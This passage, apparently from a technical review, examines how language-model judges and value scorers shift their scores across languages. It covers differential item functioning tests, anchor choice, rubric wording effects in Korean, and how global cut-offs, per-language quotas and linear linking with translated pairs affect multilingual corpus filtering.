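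Writing the instructions in the language of the text instead of English lowered the scores from Aya Expanse, a multilingual model, by 0.32 points on average and by 2.16 in Yoruba. It raised the scores from Google's Gemma 3 by 0.83, but Gemma's scores were unusually low with the basic English prompt, which may account for much of the increase. Native speakers checked the translated instructions in only some of the languages, so poor translations could explain part of Aya's drop.

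Even the direction of the language gap changed with the prompt. English texts scored 0.13 points lower than texts in low-resource languages when the judge had English instructions not to penalise other languages, and 0.21 points higher when the prompt called for step-by-step reasoning. The second figure comes from fewer tasks, so the two are not strictly comparable.

Mehrabi and colleagues also report that step-by-step reasoning gave the most consistent scores across languages, but they did not use it for machine translation, where most other prompts gave their least consistent scores. On summaries alone, the relative variation between languages was 2.1% with step-by-step reasoning and 2.5% with a prompt containing a few scored examples. This is weak evidence that reasoning makes scores more consistent, and a developer would have to test it with the intended scorer.

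### When judges compare two answers

Comparing answers side by side avoids the problem of a shifting scale, but the judges Yin tested still changed some verdicts when the language changed. Swapping the order of the two English answers changed 9.3% to 15.0% of verdicts, about as many as putting the comparison into Chinese or a mix of the two languages. Many of the verdict changes between languages cancelled out in overall accuracy. For GPT-4.1-mini, 14.4% of verdicts changed between English and Chinese, but accuracy fell by only about six percentage points.

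*Fairness or Fluency?* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested seven judges, including GPT-5.1, on professionally translated exam questions in 15 languages. When the question and only one of the two answers were in English, most judges leaned towards the English answer. They also had a slight tendency to prefer the answer to which the model assigned a higher probability. Both results seem to contradict *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, which found higher scores for less familiar languages.

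The tasks may explain the difference. A judge with weak Yoruba may fail to recognise a correct exam answer. In the other study the judges were grading poor answers, whose faults may be missed by a judge with weak Hindi. If so, weaker understanding lowers the scores of good texts and raises those of bad ones, and less familiar languages would have lower loadings in the linear model. The narrower spread of reward scores in Persian, Turkish and Hindi is consistent with this explanation, but it is still a conjecture. Scoring both the better and the worse answers in every language and comparing their drift would test it.

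*Fairness or Fluency?* also found that accuracy differed less between languages in mathematics and engineering than in subjects such as psychology and economics. Values have more in common with the second group, so results from mathematical tasks might understate how much scores from a values rubric change with language.

### German tweets and an older toxicity scorer

In an earlier example, a high-resource language also received the higher scores from Perspective API, a Google service that scores text for toxicity from 0 to 1. *Toxic Bias* (Nogara, Pierri and colleagues, 2023) compared the service's scores for German tweets with those for English translations. According to Zhou and colleagues, the study found overall that the service would lead moderators to act on about four times as many tweets in German as in English. As evidence about scorers, the study is now mainly of historical interest.

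A moderate shift in scores can produce a ratio of four if few tweets score above the cut-off. Suppose, purely for illustration, that scores follow a bell curve and 0.5% of the English versions score above the cut-off. A shift of about half a standard deviation would raise that share to 2%.

A single ratio isn't enough to tell whether German and English differ in intercept or in loading. A gap that grew with toxicity would suggest unequal loadings, but the 0-to-1 scale could also produce that pattern. If German adds a constant amount to the log-odds of toxicity, a score of 0.05 might become 0.13 while a score of 0.30 becomes 0.54 (invented figures). The gap grows from 0.08 to 0.24 even though the shift in log-odds is constant. A developer who works with probabilities should check whether the gap is constant in log-odds before concluding that the loadings differ.

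Translation could also widen the gap, since toxic tweets contain more abuse for a translator to soften. But to explain the whole four-to-one ratio, translation would have to lower the scores of about three in four of the German tweets above the cut-off enough to put them below it. In the study of Polish translations, an automatic audit found problems of any kind in about 5% of posts. That study used a newer system and a different language, and even slight softening could move a tweet that scored just above the cut-off. Still, translation alone seems unlikely to explain so large a ratio. Translating English tweets into German would help settle the question, because softening would then lower the German scores, while a bias in the scorer would still raise them.

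### From answers to value scores

These results give developers good reason to expect some drift in value scores. Scores drifted for all eight scorers in the study by Zhou and colleagues, and developers would probably build value scorers from similar models. For a prompted model, a difference of a few tenths of a point on a five-point scale is a reasonable guess, but developers would still need to measure it. The small classifiers that score whole corpora may behave differently, for instance by giving lower scores in languages missing from their training data.

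Value scores could change less than quality scores when a document is translated. Judges of quality have good reason to consider fluency, completeness and tone, all of which translation can change, but scorers can be told to ignore these when judging cruelty. Value scores could also change more, because the meaning of respect or modesty depends on social conventions, unlike the correctness of a sum. The existing studies don't show which effect is larger. They also used answers to questions, which usually have a clear purpose, while a web page may quote a view in order to mock it.

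The direction is equally uncertain. In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, a higher number always meant a better answer, so a scorer that was lenient in Hindi would look the same as one that gave higher numbers in Hindi. The two differ when a rubric includes faults. The invented page about the ageing parent has four positive criteria and one for abusive language, which counts in reverse. A scorer that is lenient by 0.2 points in Korean raises the first four scores by 0.2 and lowers the abuse score by 0.2, which raises the value score by 0.2. A scorer that gives higher numbers in Korean raises all five scores by 0.2, which raises the value score by only 0.12. On a scale that measures only harm, like the one Maini and colleagues used, the two tendencies would move the score in opposite directions.

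A developer can tell them apart by scoring the same translated pairs twice, once with 5 as the best score and once with the scale reversed.

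## When one rubric criterion behaves differently by language

If the average value score rises by 0.2 points when pages are translated from English to Korean, each of the five criteria may have risen by 0.2, or one may have risen by a full point while the other four stayed the same. Subtracting 0.2 from every Korean page's score would be reasonable in the first case but a poor fix in the second, because the one criterion may rise only on certain pages, such as those that include an elderly relative.

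A criterion shows differential item functioning (DIF) when documents with the same overall value content tend to get different scores on it in different languages. Matching documents on overall value content separates DIF from impact, which is a real difference in what people write. Wallin and Huang (2026), in *Differential Item Functioning*, point out that DIF is a discrepancy that needs explaining and does not by itself prove unfairness.

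DIF is uniform if the gap between languages is the same for weak and strong documents, and non-uniform if the gap changes with value content. In the linear model, uniform DIF means that one criterion's intercept differs between languages, and non-uniform DIF means that its loading differs.

### The standard tests

Most DIF tests compare different people or documents in each language, so they need a matching score to identify which ones should get the same result. For a rubric, this is usually either the average of all the criteria or the rest score, which leaves out the criterion being tested.

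For a criterion with ordered levels, such as 0 to 5, the developer can use ordinal logistic regression:

log-odds of scoring at least r = aᵣ + b₁ × matching score + b₂ × language + b₃ × matching score × language

Language is 0 for English and 1 for Korean, r is any level above the lowest, and the aᵣ terms reflect how common each level is. In English, b₁ is how fast the criterion rises with the matching score. If the developer subtracted the average from every matching score, b₂ is the gap between the languages for a page with an average matching score. The coefficient on the product term, b₃, is how much that gap changes with each extra point of matching score. Uniform DIF therefore appears only in b₂, and non-uniform DIF appears in b₃.

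Suppose, for illustration, that b₂ is 0.7 for respect for authority. The odds of reaching any given level are about twice as high in Korean as in English, so if half of average English pages score at least 3, two thirds of average Korean pages do. If b₃ is −0.7, the gap disappears for pages one point above the average, while for pages one point below it, the Korean odds are about four times the English odds.

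In *Using Statistical and Judgmental Reviews*, Gierl, Rogers and Klinger (1999) fit this kind of model by starting with the matching score, then adding the group, then the product of the two, and checking how much the fit improves each time. In a large sample even a trivial term is statistically significant, so they also set a minimum size, treating an increase in explained variance below 0.035 as negligible and one of 0.07 or more as large.

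The Mantel–Haenszel test is older and simpler. It sorts documents into bands by matching score, compares the two groups' odds of success within each band, and pools the results into one odds ratio. A single ratio can miss non-uniform DIF, because opposite gaps among weak and strong documents may cancel out. In *Finding Words Associated with DIF*, Maeda and Lu (2025) use a related test for questions with several score levels, which compares average scores within each band. They call a gap large if it reaches a quarter of a standard deviation. If a criterion had a standard deviation of 1.2 points, for example, that would be 0.3 points.

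### A simpler test for pairs

Translated pairs need no matching score. For each page, the developer takes the change in one criterion between English and Korean and subtracts the average change in the anchors, the criteria assumed to work identically in both languages. The average over all pages estimates the DIF:

DIF = mean change in the criterion − mean change in the anchors

Subtracting page by page also gives the right measure of uncertainty, because the spread of the differences already reflects the pairing. If the difference is larger for weak pages than for strong ones, the differential item functioning (DIF) is non-uniform.

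Regression is still useful because it allows for a scale with few levels and fixed ends, but it has to account for the pairing. An ordinary regression treats 500 pairs as 1,000 unrelated documents. Because the two versions of a page are alike, this usually overstates the uncertainty about the effect of language. A random intercept for each page, which gives every page its own baseline, corrects this. Han and Kim (2026), in *Same Rule, Different Verdicts*, include such terms in a regression on dialogues that several models judged many times.

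The choice of matching score affects what the language coefficient measures. If each version is matched on its own rest score, the coefficient measures how far a criterion has moved relative to the others. If both versions get the same matching score, such as a rating from bilingual readers, the coefficient also includes any shift that all the criteria share.

The criteria may influence one another if the scorer rates them together. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 language models mark Brazilian practice essays on five competencies. When a model gave all five marks in one request, a general impression of the essay affected all of them, which psychologists call a halo effect. Asking for each mark separately halved the effect. In a values rubric, halo could cause polite Korean verb forms to raise the scores for care and honesty as well as respect for authority. The anchor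 scores would then shift along with the faulty criterion's score, and the DIF would look smaller than it is. Separate requests reduce this problem, but a developer who plans to score all the criteria together should test that arrangement too.

Testing many criteria in many languages also produces false alarms. If five criteria are each tested in 56 languages against English, a scorer with no language bias would fail about 14 of the 280 tests at the usual 5% significance level. The developer therefore needs a stricter threshold or a second sample to confirm each result.

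### Choosing the anchors

Suppose a developer translates 500 pages like the one about the ageing parent into Korean (all figures here are invented). Care, honesty, respect for authority and depiction of AI each rise by 0.4 on average. Abusive language, reversed so that a higher number is better on every criterion, falls by 0.6. The value score rises by 0.2. The DIF depends on what the developer subtracts:

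| Standard of comparison | Each of the four that rise | Abusive language |
|---|---|---|
| None (the raw change) | +0.4 | −0.6 |
| Average of all five | +0.2 | −0.8 |
| Average of the other four | +0.25 | −1.0 |
| Median of all five | 0 | −1.0 |
| Abusive language alone | +1.0 | 0 |

Comparing abusive language with the average of all five criteria understates the problem because that average includes abusive language itself. Comparing each criterion with the average of the other four gives −1.0 for abusive language, but it also distorts the average used for the other criteria. Those four moved together, yet each appears to have DIF of 0.25. If abusive language is the only anchor, it appears to have no DIF by construction, and the other four appear to have large DIF.

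The data are the same in every row. They show that the abusive language score moved by a full point relative to each of the others, but not whether that criterion or the other four are at fault. The scorer may be generally lenient in Korean but harsh about Korean insults, or it may be generally harsh but happen to be too generous on the other four criteria. The first explanation is simpler, but preferring it for that reason is an assumption.

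Wallin and Huang give a similar example with five exam questions. Three work the same way for both groups, and two are easier for one group by 0.6 and 0.8 on the log-odds scale. If an analyst anchors on the question that is easier by 0.8, the first three all appear 0.8 harder for that group, and the group's estimated ability rises by 0.8. Both versions fit the answers equally well. More generally, *DIF Analysis with Unknown Groups and Anchor Items* (2023) explains that without a known anchor, an analyst can move a constant between the group's average and the questions without changing the fit.

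So the developer needs sound criteria to find the faulty ones, but doesn't know in advance which are sound. One approach, known as purification, is to repeatedly remove the flagged questions and match again, but Wallin and Huang warn that the list may become stable while still containing bad anchors. *DIF Statistical Inference without Knowing Anchoring Items* (2021) points out that methods which pick anchors automatically tend to assume that many questions are free of DIF. Using the median requires a similar assumption, which is risky for a short rubric. An exam with 50 questions can lose ten and still have plenty of anchors, but in a rubric with five criteria, three that shift together are enough to move the median.

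Now suppose all five criteria rise by 0.4. Because the changes are equal, comparing the criteria with each other shows no DIF. Yet every page has gained 0.4 on average, and one that scored 3.7 in English now passes a cut-off of 4.0. El Masri, Baird and Graesser point out in *Language effects in international testing* that the checks on international school tests would miss such a shift. If the translations are sound, the raw score changes in the pairs reveal it, so the developer should report them as well as the DIF.

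### What translated exams suggest

Exam translators have long known that one word can spoil a question. Gierl and colleagues repeat an example in which pupils had to say where a bird with webbed feet is most likely to live. The Swedish version used "swimming feet" for "webbed feet", which gave away the answer.

Such problems are common even in professionally run tests. *Identifying the Causes of DIF in Translated Verbal Items* (Allalouf, Hambleton and Sireci, 1999) compared Hebrew verbal reasoning questions with their Russian translations and found DIF in 34% of the questions overall and in 65% of the analogies. An analogy depends on the exact relation between a few words, so it has little context to make up for an inexact translation. A short rubric criterion that depends on a word such as "respect" or "modesty" might have the same problem if the developer translates it.

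A panel of translators attributed the DIF to differences in word difficulty, question format, content and cultural relevance. Allalouf's follow-up, *Retaining Translated Verbal Reasoning Items by Revising DIF Items*, reports that a panel rewrote 37 of the affected questions and gave them to new examinees. DIF fell in 27 and rose in 8, but only 12 of the reductions were statistically significant. Some of the improvement may be chance, because questions selected for extreme results usually look less extreme when retested. A developer who rewrites a criterion should likewise test it on new pages.

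Gierl and colleagues had less success in finding causes. They studied sixth-grade tests in a Canadian province, with 2,200 pupils in each language for each subject. At least two of three statistical methods flagged 7 of the 50 mathematics questions and 26 of the 49 social studies questions. Two professional translators independently translated the French versions back into English. The researchers compared these translations with the originals and found a difference in meaning in only 2 of the 7 mathematics questions and 6 of the 26 in social studies.

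A natural, correct translation can still change how hard a question is. In one of the clear cases, pupils had to work out a time difference. The English version used a.m. and p.m., while the French version used the 24-hour clock, which made two of the wrong answers obviously wrong.

The other 25 questions may have been flagged for reasons unrelated to translation errors. The pupils who took the French version were in immersion programmes for children whose first language is not French, and the social studies test had 24% more words in French. The matching score may also be a cause, since more than half the questions used to calculate it in social studies were themselves flagged. Gierl and colleagues said that this problem has no solution when so many questions have DIF. They published reviews of only the flagged questions, so readers can't tell whether the unflagged ones had fewer differences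 in meaning.

Maeda and Lu offer another reason why such reviews often fail. They trained language models to predict DIF between groups of American pupils from the wording of some 42,000 test questions. Many of the words that predicted it belonged to minor topics that the tests were supposed to cover. One group can be better at a topic than another group with the same total score, even if nothing is wrong with the question. Similarly, Korean pages could express more deference than English pages with the same value score, and the criterion for respect for authority would then show DIF even with a perfect scorer. This can happen when a developer compares unrelated pages, but not when the pages are translated pairs with the same content.

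### Benchmark questions in eleven languages

In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) applied the same method to two translated AI benchmarks. They analysed the answers of just over 100 open language models to MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems, in 11 languages, and to Global MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on many subjects, in seven. They estimated how hard each question was in each language and compared that with its difficulty in English. Their anchors were the quarter of questions whose difficulty ranking varied least between languages.

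| | MGSM | Global MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Tested questions with DIF, average | 48.3% | 31.8% |
| Range across languages | 34% to 63% | 21% to 69% |
| Average shift in difficulty (log-odds) | 1.14 | 1.50 |

Across both benchmarks, the typical shift changed the chance of a correct answer by about 22 percentage points overall and about 38 for the flagged questions. Swahili had the highest rate on Global MMLU and tied with Telugu for the highest on MGSM. El Masri and colleagues cite similar results from school tests, in which DIF increased with the distance between languages. For models, though, the effects of distance from English and a shortage of training text are hard to separate.

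These models were answering test questions, whereas a value scorer grades documents. The models correspond to the documents in a value-scoring study, and the test questions correspond to the criteria. But in a benchmark the questions are translated, while a developer testing a value scorer can translate the documents and leave the criteria in English. In that respect a benchmark question is more like a document than a criterion, and its DIF is closer to the interaction between language and text in reward models' scores. The figure of 48.3% therefore can't be used to estimate how many criteria in a values rubric will have DIF.

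Dhar and colleagues found that the effect of translation varied greatly from one question to another, even after they allowed for some languages being harder overall, and this finding does carry over. Difficulty rankings also agreed better across languages for science and medicine than for business, the humanities and social sciences. If values behave more like the second group, a single correction per language is likely to leave sizeable errors on particular texts.

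### The wording of a criterion in Korean and English

Han and Kim come closer to value scoring, since the models in their study were judges applying a rubric. They wrote 12 criteria for how a counsellor should behave in a support conversation, each in four forms. One criterion, in its affirmative form, requires the counsellor to summarise the conversation in the final turn. The negated form says that the counsellor does not finish the final turn without summarising. The conditional form applies only if the client has not said that a summary is unnecessary, and the fourth form puts the same condition at the end as an exception. The first two forms mean the same, as do the last two.

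Two inexpensive models from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google judged 60 English support dialogues translated into Korean and 144 short cases built to test the boundaries of the criteria. Each item existed in both languages, but the main comparison kept the conversations in Korean and changed only the language of the rubric and instructions. Chance-corrected agreement between models from different companies was 0.687 with Korean rubrics and 0.745 with English ones, a gap of 0.058 (95% interval 0.045 to 0.072).

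The form of the criterion mattered more. The odds that two models disagreed were 5.6 times as high for the negated, conditional and exception forms as for the affirmative one. The table gives the average agreement (kappa) between models from different companies.

| Form | Dialogues, Korean rubric | Dialogues, English rubric | Built cases, Korean rubric | Built cases, English rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
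| Affirmative | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| Negated | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.51 | 0.78 |
| Conditional | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| Exception | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.73 |

On the built cases, negating a criterion reduced agreement far more in Korean than in English, and most of that loss came from a few criteria. With negated Korean wording, agreement on the closing summary was −0.05, no better than chance, compared with 0.58 in English. On recommending professional help, it was 0.11 compared with 0.92. For seven of the 12 criteria the differences were small, and in four of those agreement was higher in Korean. Each figure is based on only 12 cases, so the exact values are unreliable, but a developer who looked only at the average for a whole rubric would miss this pattern.

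For example, in one verdict Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly noted that the counsellor had summarised the conversation, but then applied the negated Korean rule backwards and ruled that the counsellor had broken it. Asking for a reason before the verdict raised agreement in both languages, but neither that nor adding examples closed the gap.

Individual models also gave contradictory verdicts on the affirmative and negated forms of a criterion, in 14.1% of cases with Korean rubrics and 12.1% with English rubrics. Translating an affirmative criterion changed 10.8% of verdicts, and translating any other form changed 15% or slightly more. Some of these changes are ordinary variation between runs, which was much greater for some models than for others.

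These results don't measure DIF in the strict sense. Lower agreement doesn't show whether Korean rubrics make judges stricter or more lenient, and without human labels nobody knows which verdicts were right. Claude also drafted all the materials, and no human reviewed them before the models judged the cases. That probably doesn't explain the gap between languages, which widened to 0.085 when Han and Kim left out the two Claude judges. Their larger reference model, Claude Opus 5.5, gave contradictory verdicts on only 3.5% of the built cases with affirmative and negated Korean rules, so stronger models may largely avoid the problem. But developers with millions of pages to score have reason to use small models, which are cheaper.

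For a values rubric, it is safest to write "The text treats cruelty as wrong" rather than "The text does not describe cruelty without condemning it". Keeping the rubric in English also seems sensible, since the judges agreed more with English rules even when the conversation was in Korean.

### Likely causes in a values rubric

The causes below are still hypotheses, and the last column of the table gives an edit that would test each one.

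| Criterion | Feature of the language | Possible effect on the score | Edit to make |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respect for authority | Polite verb forms and titles in Korean or Japanese | Ordinary good manners count as deference | Change the polite forms to plain ones |
| Abusive language | Swear words with no equivalent of the same strength | The same outburst seems milder or cruder | Substitute words that native speakers rate as equally strong |
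| Religion or tradition | Everyday phrases that mention God, such as Arabic "inshallah" | A habit of speech counts as religious belief | Replace the phrase with a plain "hopefully" |
| Depiction of AI | Different everyday terms for AI systems | The scorer misses the reference or pictures a different kind of machine | Swap one term for another |

The evidence for politeness is the most indirect, because it rests on authority being the moral concern that classifiers detected slightly less well after translation into Polish. That result has other possible explanations, and it shows a change in detection, not whether scores rise or fall.

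Religious idioms could greatly affect scores under some rubrics. If a scorer using the safety scale of Maini and colleagues took "inshallah" as an indirect mention of religious belief, a large amount of harmless Arabic conversation would score 2 instead of 0. The size of the drift between the Arabic and English scores would then depend on whether the translator chose "God willing", which keeps the religious reference, or "I hope so", which drops it.

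When a criterion scores the depiction of AI, grammar may cause as much trouble as vocabulary. The common Chinese word for a chatbot contains the word for robot, which might suggest science fiction. Korean often omits a subject that is clear from context. In the page about the ageing parent, the AI on the mother's phone "is more patient with her than I am". A Korean version might leave out the AI there, and a scorer that attributed the patience to someone else would give the depiction of AI a lower score.

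Experts have a mixed record of guessing how translation affects a question, and even the direction of an effect can be hard to predict. El Masri and colleagues describe an Arabic science question whose correct answer had become longer and more technical than the wrong ones. They could not say whether this made the question harder to read or made the right answer stand out.

A developer can edit 100 Korean pages and score them again the same day, whereas Allalouf needed a new group of examinees to find out whether a revision had worked. The developer should repeat the test whenever the scoring model changes, because a new version could score Korean politeness differently. In Sunkavalli's study, replacing a model with a newer version shifted essay marks by up to 133 points out of 1,000.

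## What a shared cut-off does to a multilingual corpus

On a scale from 0 to 5, a drift of a few tenths of a point can double the number of pages that pass a filter meant to keep only the best. This is because the filter's cut-off is near the top of the scale, where there are few pages.

### Small shifts near the end of the scale

Suppose English value scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 0.8. Two other languages have the same mix of value content, but the scorer gives every page 0.4 points too many in one and 0.4 too few in the other. The developer applies a global cut-off. With these invented figures, the shares of pages that pass are:

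| Cut-off | English | Scored 0.4 too high | Scored 0.4 too low | Highest share ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 50.0% | 69.1% | 30.9% | 2.2 |
| 3.0 | 10.6% | 22.7% | 4.0% | 5.7 |
| 3.5 | 3.0% | 8.5% | 0.9% | 9.6 |
| 4.0 | 0.6% | 2.3% | 0.1% | 17 |

At a cut-off of 3.0, more than half the pages that pass in the generously scored language would have failed in English, and the harshly scored language loses 62% of the pages that should have passed. A stricter cut-off raises the ratio between the languages' pass rates because the number of pages in the tail of a bell curve falls by a larger proportion with each step up in score. Real scores may not follow a bell curve. If the number of pages fell by the same proportion with every extra tenth of a point, a shift of 0.4 would multiply the share of pages that pass by the same factor at any cut-off. A developer can measure the effect on real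 scores by adding 0.4 to every English score and counting how many more pages pass.

A filter that removes only the worst pages changes the size of the corpus much less. With a cut-off of 1.0, it keeps 89% of pages in English, 96% in the generously scored language and 77% in the harshly scored one. But it also keeps 62% of the pages it should have removed from the generously scored language, and this may not be apparent from the size of the corpus.

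### How existing filters set their cut-offs

No developer appears to have published a multilingual corpus filtered on a full values rubric. Most teams that filter such corpora for quality have decided that the cut-off should depend on the language.

In *FineWeb2*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025) describe a corpus of 5 billion documents in more than 1,000 languages. Their filters use simple measurements, such as average word length and the amount of repeated text. They tested the thresholds from the English FineWeb and four ways of adapting them by training 207 small models on text in nine languages.

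| Method | Threshold in a new language | Where the team adopted it |
|---|---|---|
| Mean and spread | As many standard deviations from the mean as in English | Repeated text |
| Same share | Removes the same share as the English threshold does in English | Word length, non-alphabetic words |
| Fixed tail | Removes 10% of a reference text | Line length, line endings |
| Median ratio | English threshold multiplied by the ratio of the two medians | Nowhere |

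For the filters on repeated text, the English thresholds had an average rank of 4.2 across the nine languages, where 1 is best. The winning method averaged 2.2 and no filtering averaged 6.2. The team did not train models with the English thresholds for the other two groups of filters, because it excluded any method with a filter that removed more than 75% of the text in some language, or with filters that removed nothing.

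Two of the adopted methods used a language's Wikipedia as the reference text, where one existed. Filters with thresholds set to cut 10% of Wikipedia removed about 40% of web pages on average. Unlike removing a fixed share of web pages, this approach lets a language with worse pages lose more of them, but it assumes that Wikipedias are comparable across languages.

Penedo and colleagues also measured how a single threshold affects different languages when the score is the language-identification software's confidence in its label. A threshold of 0.9 removes 3.5% of the pages labelled Thai and 5.4% of those labelled Arabic, but more than half of those labelled Hindi. They therefore set a separate threshold for each language, one standard deviation below the median score, and kept it between 0.3 and 0.9.

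Messmer, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025) used a per-language quota in *Enhancing Multilingual LLM Pretraining with Model-Based Data Selection*. Their corpus, FineWeb2-HQ, keeps the top 10% of FineWeb2 pages in each of 20 languages. They trained a separate classifier for each language to recognise pages that resemble exam questions, instructions with answers and similar material. Scores from separately trained classifiers have no common scale, so a global cut-off would have made little sense.

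The 10% quota is used more widely than it has been tested. Messmer and colleagues compared quotas of 10%, 15% and 20% in Chinese, German and French, and 10% gave the best results with their best classifier. With the same type of classifier trained on a smaller set of examples, 20% did slightly better than 10%. In their main experiments they kept 56% of Arabic pages and 65% of Danish ones, because a smaller share would have left fewer than about 70 billion tokens. They therefore based those quotas on how much text they needed, not on how much good text each language had.

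A fixed cut-off such as "keep everything that scores at least 3" can also keep different amounts of text depending on the scorer. In *Judging Quality Across Languages*, Ali, Brack and colleagues (2025) had three language models score web pages for educational value from 0 to 5, then trained a small scorer to reproduce each model's scores. The small scorers ranked pages very similarly, with correlations above 0.87, but the one based on Gemma gave higher scores than the one based on Mistral, which gave higher scores than the one based on Llama. On English pages with human ratings, Gemma itself tended to score a full point too high.

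Their solution was to require a page to score above the 60th percentile (or the 70th, in a stricter version) on all three scorers. Calculating the percentile separately for each scorer removes constant differences between scorers, but it removes constant differences between languages only if the developer also calculates it separately for each language.

Idahl and colleagues used their model to score FineWeb2's filtered documents in German, Spanish, French, Italian, Swedish and Finnish. The distribution of scores differed between languages, especially for commercial bias and information density, and less for educational value. They conclude that a single quality threshold may be too strict for some languages and too lenient for others, and suggest that the differences reflect what people publish in each language.

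If Finnish pages really are more commercial than German ones, a shared limit on commercial bias should remove more of them. Separate thresholds make sense if the scorer rates the same content differently across languages, or if the developer wants a minimum amount of text in every language. Idahl and colleagues compared different pages in each language, so their results can't show whether the differences come from the pages or the scorer.

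The same doubt applies to one of Ali and colleagues' results. Among the pages that FineWeb2 had kept, Lithuanian ones had noticeably higher educational scores than those in other languages. Ali and colleagues take this as a sign that FineWeb2's filters work unevenly. A scorer that gave Lithuanian text higher scores than equivalent text in other languages would produce the same result. Scoring translated pairs would show which explanation is right.

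### What carries over to values

Cut-offs work the same way whatever a score measures. Scorers that agree on rankings but use different parts of the scale are also likely to be a problem for value scores.

Messmer and colleagues could justify keeping 10% of pages because models trained on those pages did better on tests of knowledge and reading. A developer who filters for values can't rely on that result to choose a quota. They would need to test the trained model's values in every language, and scores on those tests might not mean the same thing in each language either.

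Developers can also ignore absolute scores more freely when they filter for quality than when they filter for values. A developer with a fixed token budget may reasonably want the most educational Danish pages available, however educational they are. But a developer filtering on a criterion such as cruelty may want to exclude every page that approves of it, and a quota for the least cruel pages doesn't guarantee that.

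### The same top share in every language

A per-language quota cancels a constant shift, but it assumes that every language has the same share of pages worth keeping.

Suppose 20% of pages in Language P and 5% in Language Q truly qualify, and the scorer ranks pages perfectly within each language. Keeping the top 10% of pages in each language discards half the qualifying pages in Language P. In Language Q, it keeps every qualifying page and an equal number that don't qualify.

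Whether that is worse than a global cut-off depends on which language's scores drift and how far. The figures in the table are again invented, based on 1,000 pages in each language and scores that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.8.

| Rule | Language P (200 qualify) | Language Q (50 qualify) | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10% of each language | Keeps 100, loses 100 good pages | Keeps 100, of which 50 don't qualify | 150 |
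| Global cut-off, no drift | Keeps 200 | Keeps 50 | 0 |
| Global cut-off, Q scored 0.4 too high | Keeps 200 | Keeps 126, of which 76 don't qualify | 76 |
| Global cut-off, P scored 0.4 too high | Keeps 366, of which 166 don't qualify | Keeps 50 | 166 |

When only Language Q drifts, the global cut-off makes fewer mistakes than the quota unless the drift exceeds about 0.64 points. When only Language P drifts upwards, a drift of 0.4 points is enough to make the global cut-off worse than the quota. A quota is therefore not always the cautious choice. It avoids an error that the developer could measure with translated pairs, but it relies on an assumption about the web that is much harder to check.

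How strict a quota is also depends on earlier filtering. If a previous step removed most of the spam in one language but little in another, keeping the top 10% of what remains is a stricter selection in the first language.

A quota also doesn't correct differential item functioning. Suppose polite Korean verb forms raise the value score by 0.2, but only on pages about older relatives, which make up a tenth of Korean pages. If Korean scores otherwise have the same distribution as the English ones above, a 10% quota keeps 14.5% of the pages about older relatives and 9.5% of the others. The developer gets the intended number of Korean pages, but pages about older relatives are about 1.5 times as likely to be kept as the rest.

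Separate quotas for news, forum posts and other genres would help if the drift varied by genre, as it did by question type in the study by Zhou and colleagues. These quotas would also require assuming what share of pages is good in every genre of every language.

### Linking the scales with translated pairs

Translated pairs allow a more direct correction. In linear linking, the developer uses them to convert scores in one language to the scale of another:

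score on the English scale = slope × Korean score + offset

The slope is the standard deviation of the English scores divided by that of the Korean scores. The offset is the English mean minus the slope times the Korean mean. The converted Korean scores then have the same mean and standard deviation as the English scores.

Suppose a developer scores 500 pairs. The English versions have a mean of 2.4 and a standard deviation of 0.9, and the Korean versions have a mean of 2.7 and a standard deviation of 0.75 (invented figures). The slope is 0.9 ÷ 0.75 = 1.2, and the offset is 2.4 − 1.2 × 2.7 = −0.84. The last column shows the result of subtracting the average difference of 0.3 instead.

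| Korean score | After linking | After subtracting 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| 2.7 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| 3.2 | 3.0 | 2.9 |
| 4.2 | 4.2 | 3.9 |

A Korean page that scores 3.2 just meets an English cut-off of 3.0 after linking, but falls below it after simple subtraction. The developer can set the Korean cut-off at 3.2, which has the same effect as converting billions of scores by linking.

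This is the same calculation as the mean-and-spread method that Penedo and colleagues tested, but they calculated the means and spreads from different documents in each language. A developer who did that for a value score would be assuming that pages in both languages have the same average value content. With translated pairs, the developer assumes only that translation preserves value content.

Ordinary regression is less suitable for this conversion because it predicts each page's English score and pulls those predictions towards the average. If the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.8, the regression slope would be 0.96 instead of 1.2. About 25% of the English versions would score at least 3.0, but only 20% of the Korean ones would after conversion by regression.

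Linking needs several assumptions:

- The relation between the two scales is close to a straight line, at least near the cut-off.
- The scores are about equally noisy in both languages, relative to their spread. Extra noise in Korean would widen the Korean spread and make the slope too small. Averaging several runs for each page reduces this problem.
- The pairs resemble the pages that the filter will handle. A correction from news articles may be wrong for forum posts.
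- The scorer treats translated Korean like Korean that people wrote themselves.

The last assumption matters because a developer who translates only from English estimates the correction on translated Korean but applies it mostly to original Korean. In the earlier invented example, translation into Korean added 0.10 points to a language effect of 0.20, so subtracting the full 0.30 would leave original Korean pages 0.10 too low. With a mean score of 2.0, a standard deviation of 0.8 and a cut-off of 3.0, the share of Korean pages that pass would fall from 10.6% to 8.5%, a loss of about a fifth. Using pairs translated in both directions avoids much of this error.

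Sampling error also matters. If the differences between versions have a standard deviation of 0.8, 500 pairs estimate the average shift to within about 0.07 points. Even if every other assumption held, the share of Korean pages that pass could then be between about 9% and 12%. Leaving a shift of 0.4 uncorrected would be far worse, because it would more than double that share.

Linking the value score as a whole leaves differential item functioning (DIF) in place, as a quota does. Linking each criterion separately before averaging helps if scores on that criterion shift on all Korean pages, but it won't correct a shift that occurs only on pages about older relatives.

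The method is cheap compared with translating a corpus. Testing 500 pairs in each of 56 languages besides English would require 28,000 translations. At the rate reported in *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection*, machine translation would take about four hours on one H100 processor. Checking the translations would probably cost more than producing them.

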